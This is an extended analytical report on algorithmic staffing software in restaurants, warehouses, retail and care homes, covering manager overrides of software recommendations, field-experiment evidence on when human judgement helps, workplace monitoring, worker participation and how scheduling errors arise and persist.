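A program that stores both its draft and the final schedule can list every change a manager made. Some vendors also use the changes to adjust later drafts. Harri, which sells scheduling software to restaurants, says its system learns from manager overrides as well as from sales and customer counts. If a manager takes Ben off Mondays every week, the program could learn to leave his Mondays free. But if she cuts an hour every evening to stay within the labour budget, it could learn that the restaurant needs fewer people.

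Headquarters can turn the same record into a score. The simplest is the adherence rate, the share of the software's recommendations that a manager leaves unchanged. A manager who never opens the schedule scores 100%. If the restaurant has 150 shifts a week and the manager changes 15, her rate is 90%, whether she moved those shifts to fit workers' exams or to favour her friends.

It is unclear how many service chains score managers this way. Workday's brochure for its labour optimisation product lists a built-in "schedule optimization score", but chains that use the product may not use that score to rate the managers who edit the schedules.

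The best-documented attempt to make managers follow staffing software comes from Amazon's warehouses. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a tool that rechecks staffing roughly every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours a year. Amazon disputes that figure, saying it came from hypothetical models, and says managers stay in charge.

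Managers have repeatedly overridden, disabled or dodged Amazon's staffing tools, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change their behaviour, and its plans set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. The managers said the software didn't account for conditions on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that they distrusted the software most when it seemed likely to leave their own area short of people. Moving workers can slow one area but still help the warehouse as a whole, so the overrides may have reflected both good local knowledge and self-interest.

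### The evidence from shop schedules

*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) is the research closest to the burger restaurant's situation. It studies managers who override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour in shops. According to the abstract of Kwon's dissertation, which includes a version of the study, it examines how managers can use these overrides to make a store's labour more productive. The abstract does not specify the size of the gain, which overrides helped, what data the researchers used or how they isolated the effect. The study was still a working paper in 2026, according to the reference list of *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

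The method matters because managers don't override at random. An experienced manager may change more shifts and also train staff better, which would make overrides look more useful than they are. But if managers mostly step in when a delivery is late or three people are ill, they will be changing shifts that were already going badly, and overrides will look harmful. The abstract supports the idea that overrides can help, but a chain can't use it to decide how much discretion to allow.

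A gain in productivity may also come at the workers' expense. Productivity in shops usually means sales per hour of labour. If a manager cuts a shift from ten staff hours to eight and sales fall from $1,000 to $900, sales per hour rise from $100 to $112.50, but the staff lose two hours' pay.

It is also unclear how often managers change schedules. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites a Harvard study of 99 million shifts in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of them. Indeavor sells scheduling software and blames the overrides on poor data, a problem it offers to solve, so this is weak evidence for both the number and the cause. The study it describes resembles a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman on inaccurate inputs to scheduling algorithms. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether managers were correcting schedules based on outdated employee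 availability or rejecting good schedules out of habit.

### Car parts, supermarket orders and Zara's sales

The studies in this part are about decisions on goods rather than schedules, but they give stronger evidence of when a manager's judgement adds something to a calculation.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, reports a trial at an American retailer of car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the set-up. The company's program flagged poorly selling products for removal from its shops, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned shops to two groups and, for 12 months, let the buyers' decisions stand in one group and ignored them in the other. The trial covered more than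 30,000 products.

Shops that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit than shops that followed the program. For products new to the market, however, the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most products were older and had long sales records for the program to use.

The researchers think the buyers did better on new products because they had information from outside the company. Owners of cars under warranty usually get parts through dealers, who buy from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers know early which parts are failing. Buyers told the researchers they often discussed these failures with the manufacturers. A ban on overrides would have raised the retailer's profit, but allowing them only for new products would probably have raised it more.

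*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan and colleagues, describes a later experiment at an American car-parts chain. When merchants could adjust the forecast that went into an inventory program, profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The gains were largest for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers.

The two results may differ because people intervened at different points. A merchant who corrects a forecast gives the program a missing fact and lets it calculate the rest, while a buyer who rejects a recommendation replaces the whole calculation. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments also concerned different decisions. If it is right, it would be better for the restaurant's manager to raise the forecast for the football match and let the software recalculate the staffing.

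The later experiment also found that a more accurate forecast does not always bring more profit. In the chicken example, preparing four portions more than average demand earned $8 more than preparing four fewer.

Supermarket managers improved on their ordering software by considering the work of unpacking deliveries. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues compared managers' orders with the software's advice for 19,417 combinations of item and store. Managers at the five stores consistently ordered goods earlier than advised, moving deliveries from busy days to quiet ones. The software did not account for the cost of handling goods inside the store, but the managers had to find people to unpack them. The researchers then built an ordering method based on the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the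 managers had, with similar average stock levels.

A change in timing isn't always wise, though. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), based on another field experiment, found that managers delayed ordering when the system recommended it and rushed to order when it didn't. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. An override log doesn't show whether a manager ordered early to spare Saturday's staff or out of nervousness.

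Managers at the clothing chain Zara kept following an old rule of thumb, pricing clearance stock by how soon it would run out, after the company introduced a program that aimed for the most revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance sales in which the program recommended price cuts to the person in charge of each country. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the program when Zara introduced it widely in 2010. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional week that the stock would last made managers 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation.

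Zara first showed managers the revenue figure that the program was maximising, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point to help them judge whether the figure was good. Together, the two changes raised adherence among franchise managers by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% to about 56%. Zara had deliberately left the final price to its managers. The researchers advise helping managers understand the program instead of forcing them to obey it.

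These studies measured profit, revenue or stock, which are incomplete measures for a schedule because a schedule also affects the people who work it. If the restaurant's manager moves Ben's shift so that he can sit an exam, the change may be right even if it costs the restaurant $5.

### When an override pays

An override is likely to help when the manager knows something the data lack and the company rewards her for the right outcome. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers who could override a stocking program but faced pressure from independent store owners, who worried more about cash and saw the program as a sales ploy. The managers tended to accommodate the owners, which made the forecasts worse. Similarly, a restaurant manager whose bonus depends on low labour costs may know about the match and still not schedule the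 fourth worker.

Even good overrides don't have to be right most of the time. Suppose a manager's overrides are right 40% of the time, gain $100 when they are right and lose $50 when they are wrong. The average result is

0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $50 = $10

If headquarters counted only correct overrides, it would see that she was wrong more often than right and might withdraw her editing rights. That would cost the company an average of $10 for each override she would have made. With these amounts, her overrides make money as long as more than a third of them are right. Another manager might be right 60% of the time but lose an average of $10 per override, because he gains only $50 when right and loses $100 when wrong.

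At the burger counter, the possible gain and loss depend on whether the manager adds a worker or removes one. Suppose a fourth worker costs $17 for the hour and lets the restaurant serve 12 more customers if it is busy, each worth $4 in profit before wages. Adding her gains $48 − $17 = $31 on a busy evening and loses $17 on a quiet one, so it pays if at least 36% of such evenings are busy. Removing her saves $17 on a quiet evening and loses $31 on a busy one, so it pays only if at least 65% are quiet. A manager who cuts staff therefore needs to be right much more often than one who adds staff. Headquarters may get the opposite impression, because the $17 appears in the wage bill and the 12 lost customers aren't recorded anywhere.

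Measuring the gain from an override is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Kesavan and Kushwaha solved this by ignoring the buyers' decisions in randomly chosen shops. A chain could do the same with some of its managers' changes to forecasts, but it would be wrong to ignore a change that a manager made because a worker could not come in.

Companies may be able to identify some bad overrides in advance. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found in two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers supervise a pricing program, that human changes can reduce profit, especially changes that a prior analysis predicted would do badly. Software that made such predictions could prompt the manager to reconsider those few changes and accept the rest.

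### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Managers can err by accepting the software's output without examining it or by rejecting good output, often after seeing the software make a mistake. Researchers call the second pattern algorithm aversion. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a field experiment in warehouses, cites the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey whose subtitle summarises the finding: *People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*.

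The label "AI" can make this reaction stronger. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research in which managers responded more strongly to poor performance from an AI forecast than from a traditional one. John Aloysius, commenting for the college, explains that people expect more from AI. The research also found that users make fewer adjustments as a program improves, so the distrust doesn't have to be permanent.

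The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand. People tended to settle on a fixed compromise between their own prediction and the program's, whether or not they had useful information that the program lacked. As a result, they followed the program too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't.

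Suppose the restaurant's manager always enters the midpoint between the software's forecast and her own. On an ordinary Friday, the software correctly forecasts 80 customers, but she remembers a slow evening and expects 60, so she enters 70 and makes the forecast worse. On the Friday of the match, the software still forecasts 80, while she correctly expects 100. She enters 90, which corrects only half of the error, and the counter gets three workers when 100 customers need four.

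A heavy workload can make managers depart from the software's proposals more often or less often. At Zara, each additional price that a manager had to set made departures from the program 6.8% more likely in countries where the company owned the shops. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to leave more decisions to the program when they had more prices to set. A hurried manager may fall back on old habits or accept whatever is on the screen, so a heavy workload is a poor safeguard against either failure.

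People who know the work can review recommendations well. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), 15 labour ward nurses played a simulation in which a program advised them on managing patients. They accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. But about half of the advice was bad, so the nurses had good reason to stay alert. A store manager has much less reason to check each shift the software proposes if only one in a hundred is bad.

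Loan reviewers in another field experiment in the special issue also improved on a program's results. They could do this only by sometimes disagreeing with the program, and they improved its results most when they used inconsistencies in its output to decide when to override it.

### What human review needs

Companies that promise human review of their software, and lawmakers who require it, have to make sure the reviewer has enough time. With 20 minutes to check 150 shifts, the restaurant's manager has eight seconds for each. Harri advertises that scheduling takes about two minutes. This is marketing, but a chain that planned its managers' hours around it would leave them less than a second per shift. A chain can save time by having the software flag unusual shifts, such as those that follow a short rest or differ greatly from last week's. The manager still needs time to check some of the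 others, since the software can't flag a problem that is missing from its data.

A manager reviewing a proposal also needs to know which inputs the software used. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, people judged better when to depart from the program once they knew its inputs. A manager who sees "past sales, weather, public holidays" beside a forecast knows that it doesn't account for a football match, which she couldn't tell from "Forecast accuracy 95%". She also needs to learn how her past changes turned out. In a hiring experiment described in the same special issue, overconfidence had kept many managers from using an algorithm. Feedback on their own performance raised the share who handed it the decision from 34% to 50%.

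A manager has authority when her change takes effect and she can make it without first persuading headquarters. Managers at an Amazon warehouse had little authority in 2019. BloombergQuint reports that executives told them to rely on a program that recommended where to place staff. The managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly instructed not to. Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it".

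There is a case for briefly stopping managers from correcting the software's proposals, because constant corrections can hide its faults from the people who have to fix it. But in a restaurant, customers and staff would suffer from the uncorrected mistakes. A chain could instead save the software's original draft, let the manager correct it, and compare the two afterwards.

Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's output can also make them less averse to using it, according to research by Dietvorst and colleagues that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite. A chain that locks its schedules to stop bad overrides may therefore increase the managers' distrust of the software that led to some of those overrides.

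The last requirement is that managers aren't penalized for using their authority. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on a controlled experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, which found that people are penalized for ignoring AI advice even when they know better. An adherence score can have the same effect even if nobody intends it as a punishment. If a manager's rating drops whenever she changes a shift, she is safer leaving a doubtful schedule alone.

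A chain that wants to review managers' decisions honestly can judge a sample of overrides by what the managers knew at the time, and look just as closely at bad schedules they left unchanged. Asking managers for their reasons helps if the form lets them enter the real ones. If it doesn't, some will enter false ones.

How managers use this discretion affects workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse staff, found that workers believed managers strengthened or softened an algorithm's effect on them, depending on whether the managers looked into the context behind the data. For example, two workers with the same gap in their records could fare differently if only one of their managers asked what had happened.

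## How workers are supervised, and what say they have

Managers get much of what they know about individual workers from software that chains bought to plan staffing. The software collects sales figures for forecasts and clock-in times for payroll, and managers can also use these records to see what each person did during a shift. Workers know much less about how the software sets their hours, and they can change few of its rules.

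### Planning data as a record of workers

The table shows how a chain can reuse the data it collects for planning and daily operations.

| Data | Main use | What it can reveal about one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-ins | Paying wages | Late arrivals and long breaks |
| Sales and hours worked | Forecasts and labour budgets | Sales per hour at the till |
| Scan times and order timers | Labour standards | Speed |
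| Taps on a task list | Tracking what is ready | Tasks finished and time taken |
| Headset audio | Taking orders | Words said to customers |

A checkout scanner records what customers buy, and employers can also use the time between scans to measure how fast a cashier works. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists this use of scanners among the examples of monitoring it found in public comments to the White House. The measure is imperfect because a cashier also slows down when a customer asks a question or packs slowly.

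Some shops collect data about their customers and use it to control their workers more closely, a practice the scholars Karen Levy and Solon Barocas call refractive surveillance. For example, software can predict quiet periods from counts of people coming through the door, and the shop then cuts shifts to fit them. A manager can also divide sales by the number of visitors and treat the result as a score for whoever was on the shop floor. Removing customers' names from the data doesn't protect the staff, since the schedule shows who was working.

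According to Wood, Van Oort's fieldwork in the fast-fashion industry between 2014 and 2018 suggests that Kronos's traffic-based scheduling led to more short shifts and fluctuating schedules. Customers can also rate staff directly. McDonald, Laundon and Williams (2024) describe apps through which diners rate individual waiters, sometimes answering questions about the quality of the food or the condition of the restaurant, so a waiter can get a bad score for the chef's mistake.

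### How a sales figure can decide who gets hours

Sales per labour hour can be measured for a whole site or, if each worker signs in to a till, for one person. A chain that allocates hours by the personal figure can create a gap between two equally good workers.

Suppose Ana and Ben each work 20 hours a week at the burger counter. Together they cover 20 busy hours, when either would sell $300 of food an hour, and 20 quiet hours, when either would sell $120. In the first week, Ana happens to get 15 busy hours and Ben gets five, so she averages $255 an hour and he averages $165. From then on, the software divides their 40 hours in proportion to their average hourly sales the week before, and gives the busy hours first to whoever had the higher average.

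| Week | Ana's hours | Ana's sales per hour | Ben's hours | Ben's sales per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $255 | 20 | $165 |
| 2 | 24.3 | $268 | 15.7 | $120 |
| 3 | 27.6 | $250 | 12.4 | $120 |
| 4 | 27.0 | $253 | 13.0 | $120 |

The split settles at about 27 hours for Ana and 13 for Ben. Ben can't recover because he no longer works any hours in which he could raise his average. The chain could avoid this by comparing each person's sales with what the counter normally takes in the same hours. Ana and Ben would then both score 100% in the first week and keep 20 hours each.

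In a 2015 survey by Susan Lambert, most managers agreed that they gave more hours to workers who were reliable and good at sales, according to Lee, Nigam and colleagues in *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being*. The survey doesn't show how many chains have built this practice into their software, or whether they adjust sales figures for busy and quiet shifts.

A reliability score based on clock-ins can have the same fault. Kwon and Raman found that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness, so a worker with such a schedule may score badly and lose hours. The clock-in data would not show that the schedule contributed to the lateness.

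### Burger King's headsets

Headset assistants let a chain measure how workers speak to customers. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through*, reports that Burger King was testing such an assistant in 500 American restaurants in February 2026. It gives staff recipes through a synthetic voice called Patty, and alerts the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer scans a QR code to report a dirty toilet.

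The system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Burger King told Durbin the purpose was coaching and that "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*, citing NBC News, adds that the system listens only from when customers pull up to order until they drive away. Burger King's chief digital officer described keywords as one way to work out how to define friendliness.

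Press accounts disagree about whether individual workers get a score. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say* reports that they do, whereas eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* says managers see combined figures and summaries for a location. The second account fits the company's statement better. But combined figures protect individuals only if enough people contribute to them. If Ben is the only person taking drive-through orders between two and four, the restaurant's total for those hours is his score, although a weekly total would hide it.

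Counting keywords also measures friendliness poorly. A worker who greets a regular customer by name and asks about her new baby may use none of the three phrases, while one who mutters "thank you" to every car scores well. If managers praise high counts, staff have a reason to say the words more often, whether or not customers feel more welcome.

Burger King planned to offer the wider platform, BK Assistant, to all its American restaurants by the end of 2026. Burger King's statement of purpose doesn't bind franchisees, who could still use the figures when deciding who gets Friday evening shifts. Storing no record of which worker said what would protect workers better.

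### What surveys say about monitoring

In the 2024 survey of American workers reported by Equitable Growth, 69% said their employer used at least one form of electronic monitoring. Cameras were reported by 45%, and productivity monitoring by 37%. In a larger survey by Gallup and several partners in early 2025, 42% of employees said their employer used technology to monitor performance at least a little, and 17% weren't sure.

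These figures cover all sectors, but they probably hold for lower-paid service workers too. In a survey by the California Labor Lab, people with a high school education or less were about twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to report that their employer monitored how fast they worked.

The Shift Project, which mainly studies service jobs, summarised research by Daniel Schneider and Nayuon Eom in a newsletter (Shift Project, 2025). They found that workers exposed to AI reported much more surveillance and less autonomy, and somewhat more job insecurity. Chains that already supervise staff closely may be quicker to buy AI, so the software may not have caused all of the difference.

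*New Technology, Older Workers* (Abrams, Schneider and Harknett, 2025) examines how workplace technology relates to whether older service workers intend to stay in their jobs. Schneider told Harvard Kennedy School that workers under surveillance were, on average, less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to plan to look for another. The pattern was strongest where employers tracked speed and punished slow work, and it reversed where they tracked speed and rewarded fast work.

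The contrast suggests that how managers use a measurement matters at least as much as the measurement itself. But an employer that pays bonuses for speed may also treat its staff better in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove this. Rewards can also encourage people to hurry when they shouldn't. In the 2024 survey, workers under more intense monitoring more often felt they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and reported more anxiety and injuries.

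### When the manager has no reason to give

Suppose a worker's hours fall from 28 a week to 20 and she asks why. A manager who wrote the schedule by hand might say that trade is slow, or that she asked for fewer evenings, and she can answer that she withdrew that request a month ago. If the manager says "the system did it", she has nothing to dispute. The cause could be a lower forecast, a smaller labour budget, an outdated availability form or a poor sales score, and the manager may not know which.

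The same phrase can hide a manager's own decision. If she cut a worker's hours after an argument, the worker cannot tell whether she or the software made the cut. An override log could show this in seconds, but the worker would need someone willing to check it.

Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that software shifts assigning tasks and judging performance away from managers' discretion and overlooks contributions that are hard to count, such as mentoring. The essay offers no new data, but its examples apply to restaurants. A shift leader who spends an hour teaching a new cook to use the fryer safely may lower that hour's sales per worker. A manager who was there knows why, and explaining the figure to headquarters becomes part of her job.

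Managers also remain responsible for how people feel about their work. In 2021, Wood thought algorithms could not take over this part of directing staff. Workers may blame the manager for a schedule she barely influenced. A Shift Project (2025) newsletter reports Tyler Woods's finding that workers with less than two weeks' notice of their schedules were more likely to feel that supervisors treated them unfairly and disrespectfully. Some of those supervisors may have been disrespectful, while others may have passed on late changes from headquarters.

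A manager can explain a worker's hours better if the software shows which conditions limited them. For example, a worker who is told "The site's budget fell by 30 hours, and you can't work weekends" can check both facts and could change her weekend availability.

### Favouritism and rules

Managers can also be unfair when they set schedules themselves. Before designing their tool, Lee and colleagues interviewed nine shift workers and two scheduling managers in fast food, retail and healthcare. Some workers who were close to their manager could tell her what they wanted, which may have got them better schedules. In larger workplaces, workers dealt with middle managers and never met the person who wrote the schedule.

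Managers also make mistakes. One fast-food worker in the study had a manager who repeatedly scheduled him on days when he was unavailable. He thought everyone would probably be happier with software because "managers sometimes do forget some things you mention". An optimiser that treated his availability as a hard constraint would have prevented these scheduling errors, provided someone had entered the right days.

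Rules can also spread unpopular work evenly. If ten workers can close the restaurant and it needs two of them each night, a program can give each person seven closing shifts every five weeks. A manager writing the schedule herself might leave her friends off those shifts without noticing. The rule limits favouritism only if she can't quietly change the schedule, but she needs to be able to change it when the software makes a mistake. A record of her edits, listing the workers affected, would let her make corrections and would show if the same two people were always taken off the closing shift.

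Other workers would rather deal with a person. One healthcare worker told Lee and colleagues that this was because "there's a level of empathy there". Some managers took account of needs they had learned about in conversation, such as a single mother's need for more hours. Colleagues might call that kindness or favouritism. A written rule that gives extra hours to people in financial need would apply to everyone, but staff would have to disclose their finances to benefit from it.

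A consistent rule can still be unfair. A program that gives the most hours to workers who are available at the most times applies the same formula to everyone, but parents and students will usually get fewer hours. The advantage of a rule is that workers could examine it and argue about it, but only if they know what it is.

### What workers can check and change

Workers can usually enter their availability, ask for time off and offer a shift to a colleague. They can often compare their recorded hours with their payslip and report a missing clock-in. But a worker who sees only her own shifts, and not the forecast, can't tell whether the whole site lost hours or only she did.

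Lee and colleagues found that the methods workers used to state their availability didn't cover their preferences. Suppose Ben likes mornings but would work evenings if necessary. If he marks evenings as available, the optimiser treats them as no worse than mornings. If he marks them as unavailable, it can't give him any, and he may lose hours. He needs a third option that makes the optimiser add a small penalty to his evening shifts.

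Workers can also collect evidence themselves. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) cites research on people who respond to monitoring by doing their own surveillance to protect themselves, and describes how workers might make sense of a system together. At the burger restaurant, one worker's photographs of her schedule would show that her hours fell. Photographs from all thirty employees could show whether everyone's hours fell and whether those with low sales lost the most, but they wouldn't reveal the formula.

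### A tool for stating preferences

Lee and colleagues built a web tool in which workers describe the schedules they want and the rules they think a manager should follow. They tried it with 25 shift workers, 11 of them in fast food, and showed it to three fast-food managers who wrote schedules by hand.

Workers first ranked their tasks. They then rated features of a schedule, such as total hours or working the same days each week, and made a series of choices between two invented schedules. From these choices, the tool estimated a weight for each feature using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In simplified form,

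chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A schedule's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Suppose a worker gives a weight of 1.5 to working only on weekdays and 0.5 to keeping the same days. Schedule A has only weekday shifts, but the days change from week to week. Schedule B has the same days every week, including Saturday. The scores differ by 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that she chooses A.

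In a similar exercise, workers chose which of two invented colleagues should get a preferred shift. They gave the most weight to reliability, then performance, and the least to seniority. After making the comparisons, they tended to give reliability and performance a little less weight, and some signs of need, such as having received fewer hours than requested, a little more. So these workers didn't object to rewarding good work, which makes it even more important that a sales score reflects how well someone worked rather than which shift they had.

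No schedule feature mattered to everyone in the same way. Of the 18 people who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. One worker at first cared most about her total hours, but realized through the comparisons that working only weekdays mattered more to her, and planned to tell her manager.

The tool predicted choices between colleagues with 84% accuracy but choices between schedules with only about 56%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Still, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the tool's estimate of their schedule preferences to the weights they had entered themselves. The researchers note that participants paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy. So the workers' approval doesn't show that the tool could write schedules they would like.

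Workers' preferences also conflict, and somebody has to decide how to settle those conflicts. Of three managers, one thought fairness meant rotating the popular tasks, another thought it meant respecting availability, and the third wanted to share hours equally. All three leaned towards satisfying everyone to the same extent. Suppose one schedule satisfies Ana at 9 out of 10 and Ben at 3, while another satisfies both at 5. An optimiser that maximises total satisfaction would select the first, by 12 points to 10, while one that maximises the lowest score would select the second, as the managers probably would.

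The managers saw example schedules, but the study reports no workplace that used the tool. It shows that workers can state preferences that current forms don't collect, but not whether a chain would accept a higher wage bill to meet them. Workers who prefer a person to software asked that a human still review and approve the schedule.

### What union contracts add

A union can negotiate over the rules, including what managers may do with the data. Equitable Growth points to a collection of contract clauses at the Berkeley Labor Center, which shows unions of nurses, public employees and professional athletes, among others, negotiating for notice of automated management tools and limits on their use.

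Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members for Equitable Growth in early 2025. Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers, and 42% didn't know. The most common clause, reported by 23%, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools. Eighteen percent reported a right to an explanation of how the employer will use the data, and 12% a right to correct it. These groups overlap because a contract can have several clauses.

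Members in retail were among the least likely to report such clauses, although retail workers report high exposure to the tools. The survey reached only 27 members in leisure and hospitality, too few for a reliable figure on hotels and restaurants. Because it asked about tracking, it may also have missed clauses on how a program assigns shifts.

Members covered by these clauses were more likely to say they understood the tools and had meaningful input into the technology at their jobs. Rights to notice, explanation, access and correction were associated with a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection and a right to dispute decisions were not. The clauses may not have caused the difference, because a union that is good at involving its members may both win more clauses and keep members better informed.

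A right to correct data would help Ben if the till had credited his sales to Ana, but not if his sales figures were accurate and low because he worked quiet shifts. In that case, his union would have to negotiate over how the software uses sales to divide hours. About a quarter of the members surveyed said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but had no meaningful input into the technology.

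## How errors arise, go unnoticed and get corrected

A worker can understand exactly how a program cut her pay and still be unable to correct the error, because someone else controls the setting. Often her manager cannot change it either. How long an error lasts depends largely on where it started, since that affects who can see it, what evidence it leaves and who can fix it.

### Five places where an error can start

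The table sorts errors by origin, with examples from the burger restaurant.

| Origin | Example | Who may notice | Trace it leaves | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Nobody entered the football match | Store manager | A gap between forecast and sales, if staff can serve the extra customers | Store manager, or the vendor if there is no field for the fact |
| Labour standard | 1.6 minutes per customer instead of 2.0 | Counter staff | Queues and skipped tasks, which often go unrecorded | Headquarters |
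| Objective | The optimiser counts only wages, so short rests cost nothing | Staff who close and then open | Resignations months later | Headquarters, sometimes with the vendor |
| Coded rule | The program measures rest from the scheduled finish | A worker who leaves late | Clock-out times that don't match the schedule | Headquarters or the vendor |
| Record of hours | Payroll deducts a break that Ana worked through | Ana | Often none | Store manager or payroll office |

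A store manager can often correct a wrong input herself, such as a forecast that is too low for the day of a sports match, and the error may affect only one site for a day or two. An error lasts longer if the program has no field for the missing fact, as when a site has a second dining room and the designers never allowed for one.

A wrong labour standard is easy to mistake for slow work. The staff know that serving a customer takes two minutes, but headquarters sees only a restaurant that misses its targets. Comparing sites helps to tell the two problems apart. If only two restaurants in a chain of 300 miss the standard, the cause is probably local, but if 280 miss it, the standard is probably wrong.

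A scheduling program with the wrong objective still works as designed, so no test of its code will catch the error. The error shows up in records the program may never use, such as resignations by workers who repeatedly had to close one night and open the next morning.

A wrongly coded rule may fail only when a shift doesn't go to plan. Suppose Ana must have at least 11 hours of rest between shifts, and is due to finish at 11 pm and start at 10 the next morning. If she leaves at 11.40 pm, she gets only 10 hours and 20 minutes, but a program that checks only scheduled times will report no breach. To find it, somebody has to compare the time clock records with the schedule.

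The first person to notice an error usually can't change the setting that caused it, though they may be able to correct some wrong inputs. A counter worker may have to tell the store manager, who tells a district manager, who tells the team that sets labour standards. If the worker and both managers each pass on 70% of problems, about 34% reach the team. If the repair also needs the vendor, and the team passes on 70% as well, only about 24% reach the vendor.

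### Why small errors in shared settings last

Suppose a wrong setting removes 15 minutes a week from everyone's paid hours. At $16 an hour, each worker loses $4, which few people will dispute with their manager. In a chain with 10,000 workers, the losses add up to $40,000 a week, or about $2.1 million a year.

Mistakes made by hand tend to add up to less than an error in a shared setting, which shifts every timesheet in the same direction. If 10,000 timesheets each contained an independent error of 15 minutes, as likely to favour the worker as the employer, most of the errors would cancel out. The net error would typically be about $400 a week, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

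A shared setting is also easy to repair, since one change corrects it for everyone. But the company holds the data that would reveal the error, and it has more reason to look for errors that raise its costs. An extra $40,000 a week in wages would exceed the labour budget and someone would ask why, whereas a saving of the same size may look like good management. Errors that favour the employer can therefore last longer, even if nobody intended them.

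### Stopwatch times at Brookdale

A wrong labour standard can do much more harm in a care home than in a burger restaurant. Brookdale Senior Living is the largest American operator of assisted-living homes, which provide housing, meals and help with tasks such as washing and dressing. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) examined Brookdale's staffing program, Service Alignment, using court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees.

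The program came from Alterra Healthcare, which became part of Brookdale in a series of mergers. About twenty years before the article, executives had timed caregivers with stopwatches as they made beds, changed soiled briefs and did other tasks. Brookdale extended the program to all its homes between 2013 and 2016. The company assessed which tasks each resident needed help with. The program then added up the minutes for those tasks on each shift and converted the total into a number of employees. Andrew Smith, the chief executive at the time, told financial analysts that one of the main goals was "to make sure that we don't over-staff".

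Managers and staff soon reported conditions that the timings didn't fit. In Chicago, the lifts were so small that bringing residents to dinner took more trips than the program allowed for. At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, the program recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings. Near Fort Worth, residents often couldn't undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes allowed. Former managers said a shower could take two or three times as long for people with dementia, who may refuse to undress in front of a caregiver they don't remember.

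The lifts and the showers suggest that the labour standards are wrong. If six residents with dementia need showers on the same shift, a standard of 20 minutes each allows two hours. If the showers take two to three times that long, they fill four to six hours, and the caregivers have to make up the extra two to four hours by doing less for someone else.

Even with every task time right, the program can assign too few people when a home has separate buildings. For example, the residents of a home with four buildings might need 900 minutes of care during an eight-hour night. One caregiver supplies 480 minutes, so the formula gives 1.9 caregivers, which rounds up to 2. At any moment, at least two buildings then have no staff in them. The calculation must also require at least one person in each building.

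Carri Chan, who studies healthcare operations at Columbia Business School, told the Post that patients with unique needs bring a lot of variation. A chain-wide standard can therefore be far too low for a home where most residents have dementia.

### What happened to the complaints

In response to the Chicago complaint, Brookdale sent someone to study how long it took to move residents around the building, then restored the earlier staffing level, according to one of the home's former managers. In Denver, by contrast, Greg Brown resigned in 2019 after three months as head of a home with four buildings. He told the Post that the program didn't recognise the buildings as separate and that leaving some unattended would be dangerous.

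Patricia McNeal, who managed a home in Jacksonville, Florida, said she repeatedly asked for more staff. Several times, Brookdale sent people to help reassess her residents, but she said this never brought her more staff hours. A new assessment can correct the list of tasks a resident needs, but it doesn't change the minutes allowed for each task. If those are too low, the calculated staff hours will still be too low.

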